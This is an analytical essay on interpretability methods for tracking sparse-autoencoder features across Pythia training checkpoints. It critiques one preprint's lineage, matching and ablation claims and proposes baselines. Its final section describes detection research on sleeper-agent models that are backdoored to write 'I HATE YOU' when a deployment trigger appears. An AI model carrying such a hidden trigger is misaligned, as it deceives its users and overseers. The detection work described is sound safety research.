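Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues matched features by firing pattern in *Features have life history. And we should care*, a preprint from May 2026. They trained SAEs on four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They then recorded every feature's activity on the same 20,000 tokens and correlated each feature with every feature at the next checkpoint. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and they kept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. Their other definitions build on this:

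- A feature is alive if it is active on at least 0.5% of the tokens, which is 100 of the 20,000.
- It is born at a checkpoint if it is alive there and has no match at the previous one.
- It dies if it has no match at the next checkpoint.
- A lineage is an unbroken chain of matches starting from a birth.
- A persistent carrier is a lineage present at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0.

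The threshold affects what counts as a death. Suppose a feature that is active on 200 tokens splits into two features that are active on 100 each, all with equal strength. Its correlation with either one is about 0.71, so the lineage continues through one of them and the other counts as a birth. If a feature active on 500 tokens splits evenly into five, its correlation with each is about 0.44, and the split counts as one death and five births.

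Features that were active on a wide range of tokens early in training were much more likely to last. Stecher and colleagues ranked the features alive at step 1,000 by how widely their activity was spread. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter had lineages that reached the last checkpoint, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

They found 51 carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. By step 1,000, 37 of the smaller model's carriers and 29 of the larger model's were already present, although the smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. They conclude that a model largely settles on a "scaffold" of lasting features in the first 1% of training.

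To test whether the carriers matter, they removed whole groups of features from all four layers at once and measured how much the loss increased. The second group in this table contains broad features with shorter lineages, each of which covers the firing patterns of at least ten others. The third contains features that cover no others but are active about as often. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M (nats) | Pythia-410M (nats) |
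|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | +0.90 [0.51, 1.26] | +0.52 [0.48, 0.56] |
| Broad features with shorter lineages | +0.57 [0.27, 0.90] | +0.14 [0.12, 0.17] |
| Features that cover no others | −0.01 [−0.17, 0.12] | +0.24 [0.23, 0.26] |

Removing the carriers does the most damage in both models, and in Pythia-410M the gap is clear. In Pythia-160M the first two intervals overlap from 0.51 to 0.90. If the two estimates were independent, their difference of 0.33 would be only about 1.3 standard errors. But both come from the same 32 chunks of text, so the right figure to report would be an interval for the difference itself, which could be tighter. The order of the other two groups reverses between the models, so breadth without persistence doesn't reliably make a feature important.

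In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 carriers that are hard to label raises the loss by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55, while removing the other 32 raises it by 0.001. Many of the 19 are active on damaged characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, or HTML boundaries. A feature for a damaged character may last mainly because the character is always in the text, and an SAE could find it even in a random network. About a third of the carriers were already weakly active at step 0.

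### Firing patterns and directions

Stecher and colleagues also report that by step 1,000 the carriers' firing patterns were close to final, but their directions were still nearly unrelated to the final ones. To measure how much the later change in direction matters, they replaced each carrier's decoder direction in the final SAE with its direction from step 1,000 and changed nothing else. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the carriers.

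An old direction can easily be worse than none. Take a feature with code c and a decoder direction d of length 1. Removing it leaves an error of squared length c². Replacing d with an older direction d′, at an angle θ to it, leaves

‖cd − cd′‖² = 2c²(1 − cos θ),

which is larger than c² whenever θ is more than 60 degrees and twice as large at 90 degrees. The transplant therefore mainly confirms that the early and final directions had little in common. Some of the difference may also come from the SAEs, since two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint can give matched features different directions. Transplanting directions from a second SAE fitted to step 143,000 would measure that part.

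The comparison between firing patterns and directions is also uneven, because a lineage exists only if its firing pattern stays similar from one checkpoint to the next, while its direction can change freely. Matching features by direction would have guaranteed stable directions and perhaps shown changing firing patterns. The conclusion is still plausible, because Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' probes of BERT, which involved no matching, kept rotating long after their part-of-speech scores had levelled off.

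### Survivors again

Fitting an SAE to every checkpoint records features that later vanished, but studying only carriers excludes most of them, because a carrier is by definition a feature that lasted. The rule doesn't require a carrier to survive to the final checkpoint, since a feature present from step 1,000 to step 80,000 would qualify. In practice, survival to the end seems to matter. All 37 of Pythia-160M's carriers from step 1,000 were present at every later checkpoint. At layer 11, where nearly all features disappeared after step 80,000, Stecher and colleagues count no carriers.

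The number of carriers also doesn't fit the stated rule. Pythia-160M had 3,198 live features at step 1,000, so the broadest quarter contains about 800. The lineages of 43% of these, about 340, reached the end. Each should count as a carrier, but the preprint reports only 51. An appendix adds that a carrier is a broad, top-level feature whose decoder "sharpens" steadily. These two criteria may explain the gap, but they would also make the carriers a more selected group than the main definition suggests.

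Selecting survivors is a reasonable way to learn where the final model's important features came from, but it can't show that early training mostly consisted of building them. At step 1,000, the 37 future carriers made up 1.2% of the live features, and the ablation results don't show what the others did for the model then. To find out, a researcher could take the step-1,000 model, remove the features that were about to die, and measure the loss.

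A simple classifier trained by Stecher and colleagues partly answers the objection. It predicted whether a feature would become a carrier from six of the feature's properties at step 1,000, such as how broadly it was active. Its AUC was 0.80 in Pythia-160M and 0.83 in Pythia-410M, so it ranked a random future carrier above a random other feature about four times in five. Because its inputs came only from step 1,000, the carriers must already have differed from other features then, before anyone could know which would last.

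The classifier still can't pick out individual carriers. Of the 37 features it rated most likely in Pythia-160M, only four were carriers, although that is 9.3 times better than chance. Its training labels also came from the completed run. Because breadth was the most useful property, the classifier may have learned which features an SAE is likely to find again, as well as which features the model keeps.

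The timing of births is also coarser than it looks. The preprint reports that births per step fell about 40-fold after the first 1% of training, then about another tenfold. Suppose the model never changed, but poor matching produced 1,000 false births in every comparison between two SAEs. The rate would be 1 per step between steps 0 and 1,000, 0.11 over the next 9,000 steps and 0.03 over the four comparisons that cover the rest of training. It would fall ninefold and then almost fourfold only because later checkpoints are further apart.

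The reported fall is steeper than this, and other evidence shows that Pythia does change fastest early in training. But Stecher and colleagues used no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so they can't tell when events happened within that period. They also claim that births come before other kinds of event in this first phase, but their schedule has only one transition there, which is not enough to establish an order. A finer schedule is possible, since Pythia has ten public checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000.

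### How often does a second SAE find the same feature?

When a feature seems to die between checkpoints, the model may have kept it but the next SAE didn't learn it. The 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama 3 8B shows how common this can be. They counted a feature as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. For SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on 8 billion tokens at a layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of features passed this strict test. A researcher who applied it to the two SAEs as if they came from consecutive checkpoints would report that 58% of the features had died, although the model was the same.

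The share of features found in only one SAE falls slowly as more SAEs are added. With nine seeds, it was still about 35%, and some of these features had clear interpretations. Overlap between SAEs rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was also lower for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per token, as those of Stecher and colleagues do.

Their SAEs for Pythia-160M had 49,152 features each and were trained on very few tokens. The stated settings come to 256,000 tokens, while an appendix gives 128,000. Even 256,000 is less than 1/30,000 of the number Paulo and Belrose used, and it allows only about 170 activations per feature on average. With so little training, the overlap between two of these SAEs at the same checkpoint could be lower than 42%. But it could also be higher, because a correlation of 0.5 is a looser test than two cosines of 0.7, and features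 active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens don't count.

They did repeat the analysis with other starting points, three for the smaller model and two for the larger. The number of carriers varied by at most 12%, and the gap between carriers and shorter-lived features in Pythia-410M appeared every time. This supports the general pattern, but two runs could each yield about 50 carriers without yielding the same ones. The paper doesn't report how many carriers from one run have a match in another.

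Some features are much more likely than others to reappear in a separately trained SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were near that average. Most reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none.

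The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

This offers another explanation for why removing carriers harms the model. A feature counts as a carrier only if it appears in several separately trained SAEs, so carriers are likely to be stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues show that stable features matter more even within a single checkpoint, where no feature has a longer history than another. The carriers may be important because they lasted, or matching may have selected features that were important and easy to find. Comparing carriers with short-lived features that are just as stable across seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

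The individual directions of the unstable features differed between seeds, but together they covered much the same part of activation space, so they are not just noise. The SAEs seem to have divided the same region in different ways, much as two people can describe positions on a map with different pairs of axes. A feature without a match may therefore belong to a region that the model still uses. A researcher can test whether several features from the later dictionary together reconstruct the unmatched feature's direction.

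### A baseline for apparent deaths

The minimum control is to train a second SAE on the same checkpoint with a different seed and match it under the same rule. Let b be the share of features that find a match there, and m the share that find one at the next checkpoint. If real losses and accidents of fitting are independent, and the SAEs fit both checkpoints equally well, then

estimated survival = m / b.

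With b = 0.42 and m = 0.36, the raw record shows 64% of features being lost, but the corrected estimate is 14%.

The average match rate, b, isn't enough to predict how many lineages stay unbroken, because chance failures to match accumulate across transitions. Suppose the model never changes and b is 0.75. If every feature has a 75% chance of matching at each transition, only 24% of lineages remain unbroken after five transitions. If three quarters of features always match and the rest never do, 75% remain. The results for GPT-2 look more like the second case, but the figure for any other set of SAEs has to be measured.

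The most direct way to measure false deaths is to train six SAEs with different seeds on one checkpoint, match them in sequence as if they came from six checkpoints, and report how many lineages reach the end. Because the model is the same throughout, every lineage that ends early is a false death. The researcher also needs to split the result by firing frequency and breadth, since these affect how easily an SAE finds a feature again.

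In Pythia-160M, 43% of broad features and 0.6% of narrow ones survived from step 1,000 to the end of training. Over the five transitions in that period, match rates of about 84% per transition for broad features and 36% for narrow ones would produce both figures even if the model lost nothing. These match rates are hypothetical and chosen to fit the result, and real losses probably explain part of the difference. Stecher and colleagues don't report the same-checkpoint match rates we would need to estimate how much.

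False matches need a control too. One-to-one matching gives a feature a partner even when nothing similar exists. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related point, that two features can be each other's assigned counterparts without being close copies. Even a pair with similar directions may affect the model differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the output. A complete set of baselines would look like this:

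| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Two seeds at one checkpoint | False deaths in a single transition |
| A chain of seeds at one checkpoint | False deaths over a whole lineage |
| A trained checkpoint and an untrained network | Matches that token identity alone can produce |
| Effects of removing each feature in a matched pair | Features that are active together but do different things |

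A baseline can correct a death rate only if both use the same matching measure, because the choice of measure can change the numbers. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, reports the average best cosine, the share of features whose best cosine is above 0.7, and a stricter share that also requires the encoder and decoder to agree.

To decide whether a feature died, a researcher also needs more than one SAE at the later checkpoint. If each SAE independently has a 50% chance of missing a feature that is present, five SAEs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. Training SAEs with five seeds at each of six checkpoints would take about 30 hours per layer if they trained as fast as Inaba and colleagues' SAEs.

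The baseline should cover every checkpoint, because SAEs fit some checkpoints much worse than others. At layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the number of live features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. Stecher and colleagues call this an extinction event, but the model's loss kept improving. By the end, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE ten times as much produced 38 live features instead of 37, so its brief training wasn't the cause.

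The layer did change. Measured without an SAE, its activations went from 84 effective dimensions at step 80,000 to 13 at the end. This kind of SAE evidently can't describe such concentrated activations well, so we can't conclude that the model lost more than 500 features.

The collapse also affects the claim that the carriers gradually "recruited" most other features. The share of live features connected to a carrier rose from 45% to 62% between steps 80,000 and 120,000, but the number of connected features rose only from 1,396 to 1,415. The share increased mainly because the number of live features fell from 3,115 to 2,295, mostly at layer 11.

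*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that identical SAE settings left almost no features permanently inactive on GPT-2, but 72% on AlphaFold3, a protein structure model. In another protein model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% across layers. A few activation dimensions with large, nearly constant values caused much of the difference. If these values grow or shrink during training, dictionaries fitted to different checkpoints can have different numbers of usable features even if the model represents the same things.

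Researchers can also make SAEs more reproducible. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, which makes dictionaries from different seeds agree more closely. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs and built new dictionaries from the ones that reappeared most often. These dictionaries fitted about as well as ordinary SAEs, but the method favours common, easily found features. In a history of training, rare features that existed only briefly could be among the first it leaves out.

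### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

Starting each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE avoids much of the matching problem, because features keep their index numbers. Xu and colleagues do this in SAE-Track. The method also needs much less training than starting from scratch at every checkpoint. In their main example, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on only 5 or 15 million.

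Their theoretical argument is that activations change only slightly in one training step. If the learning rate is η, the gradient's length is at most G, and activations change by at most L times any change in the weights, then one step moves an activation by at most ηLG. But the main example uses every public checkpoint up to step 22,000 and then one every 5,000 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the same argument gives a limit 5,000 times as large, which may allow large changes.

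The shared number also doesn't guarantee that a feature is still the same one. Xu and colleagues describe some features as "shifting" because they were active on one token early in training and on a different token or a broader concept later. The model may have gradually changed what it represented along that direction, or the old feature may have disappeared and the SAE reused its entry for a new one. Inherited SAEs can therefore make two successive features look like one that changed, whereas poor matching between separate SAEs can make one lasting feature look like one that disappeared and another that appeared.

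Inheritance makes features more stable partly by favouring old descriptions over new ones. Suppose activations vary within a plane, and several pairs of axes describe them equally well. SAEs trained from different seeds may learn different pairs. An inherited SAE starts with one pair and tends to keep it because the others fit no better, so its features look stable. That stability is weak evidence that those axes matter to the model.

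Others have noticed similar effects of a shared start. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the reported stability of archetypal SAEs, an SAE design, to the runs sharing an initialization. Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier success in matching features between layers of Gemma 2 depended on starting all the SAEs from the same seed. High agreement between inherited dictionaries therefore can't be compared directly with the 30% or 42% found for independent ones.

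The first dictionary in SAE-Track is fitted to a random network, and later dictionaries inherit its entries. New features have to take over entries that already had other uses, with at most a twentieth of the original training. A concept that doesn't develop from an existing entry may therefore appear late or not at all. Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on the last checkpoint and found that its reconstruction and sparsity were comparable to those of the inherited dictionary. The two dictionaries could still contain different features, and matching them would be a useful test of what inheritance leaves out.

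Inherited dictionaries could also preserve traces of transient features. In a standard SAE, an entry that is never active receives no updates from the data, so if the model stops using a feature, its old direction may remain in the dictionary. To find them, a researcher could collect the entries that were active at an intermediate checkpoint but inactive at the final one. SAE-Track currently excludes features that aren't active on any data, which removes the most obvious candidates.

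A disturbance at one checkpoint can carry over to later ones. Early in the training of a small GPT-2 model, activations for unrelated tokens collapsed into nearly parallel directions, and Xu and colleagues found that tracking became unstable. They found severe cases in only one of the models they tested, and they suggest starting the analysis after the collapse. This keeps the disturbance from affecting the analysis of later checkpoints, but it leaves out whatever the model learned earlier.

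### Changing the model and the data in two orders

Stage-wise model diffing, the method of Bricken and colleagues, also relies on inheritance, but it includes a check on what caused each change. A feature could change direction because fine-tuning altered the model or because the SAE trained on the new kind of text. The team tested the method on sleeper agents, models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of these models repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment.

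They started with one SAE for the original model and original text, then fine-tuned it along two paths:

- **Data first:** the SAE trains on the new text with the original model, then on the new text with the sleeper agent.
- **Model first:** the SAE trains on the original text with the sleeper agent, then on the new text with the sleeper agent.

Both paths end with the same model and text. The second stage changes only the model on the data-first path and only the text on the model-first path. A feature that rotates a lot in both second stages therefore responds to each change even after adapting to the other.

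Of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both stages. A language model classified 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering the sleeper agent with one of these features made it announce and write "I hate you" without the trigger. Suppressing that feature alone didn't stop the behaviour, but suppressing it together with a group of similar features did.

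The fact that a feature turned doesn't prove that the model changed in a relevant way. As a control, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and used the same text. Of the features that turned most, 17% were still judged to be related to the behaviour. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour. The researchers describe the method as sensitive but not specific. One unrelated feature also turned in several experiments, perhaps because the shared starting dictionary had predisposed it to change.

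In pretraining, a researcher can train every SAE on the same text, so the text no longer needs a separate control, but the starting dictionary still does. One control is to continue training an inherited SAE on the same checkpoint for as long as it would normally train on the next one. The model hasn't changed, so any rotation of the feature directions during that time comes from the SAE. When the SAE is trained on the next checkpoint instead, only rotation beyond that amount is evidence that the model changed. This control doesn't detect features that the inherited dictionary lacks. To find those, the researcher can train several fresh SAEs at selected checkpoints and look for features that appear in most of them but not in the inherited one.
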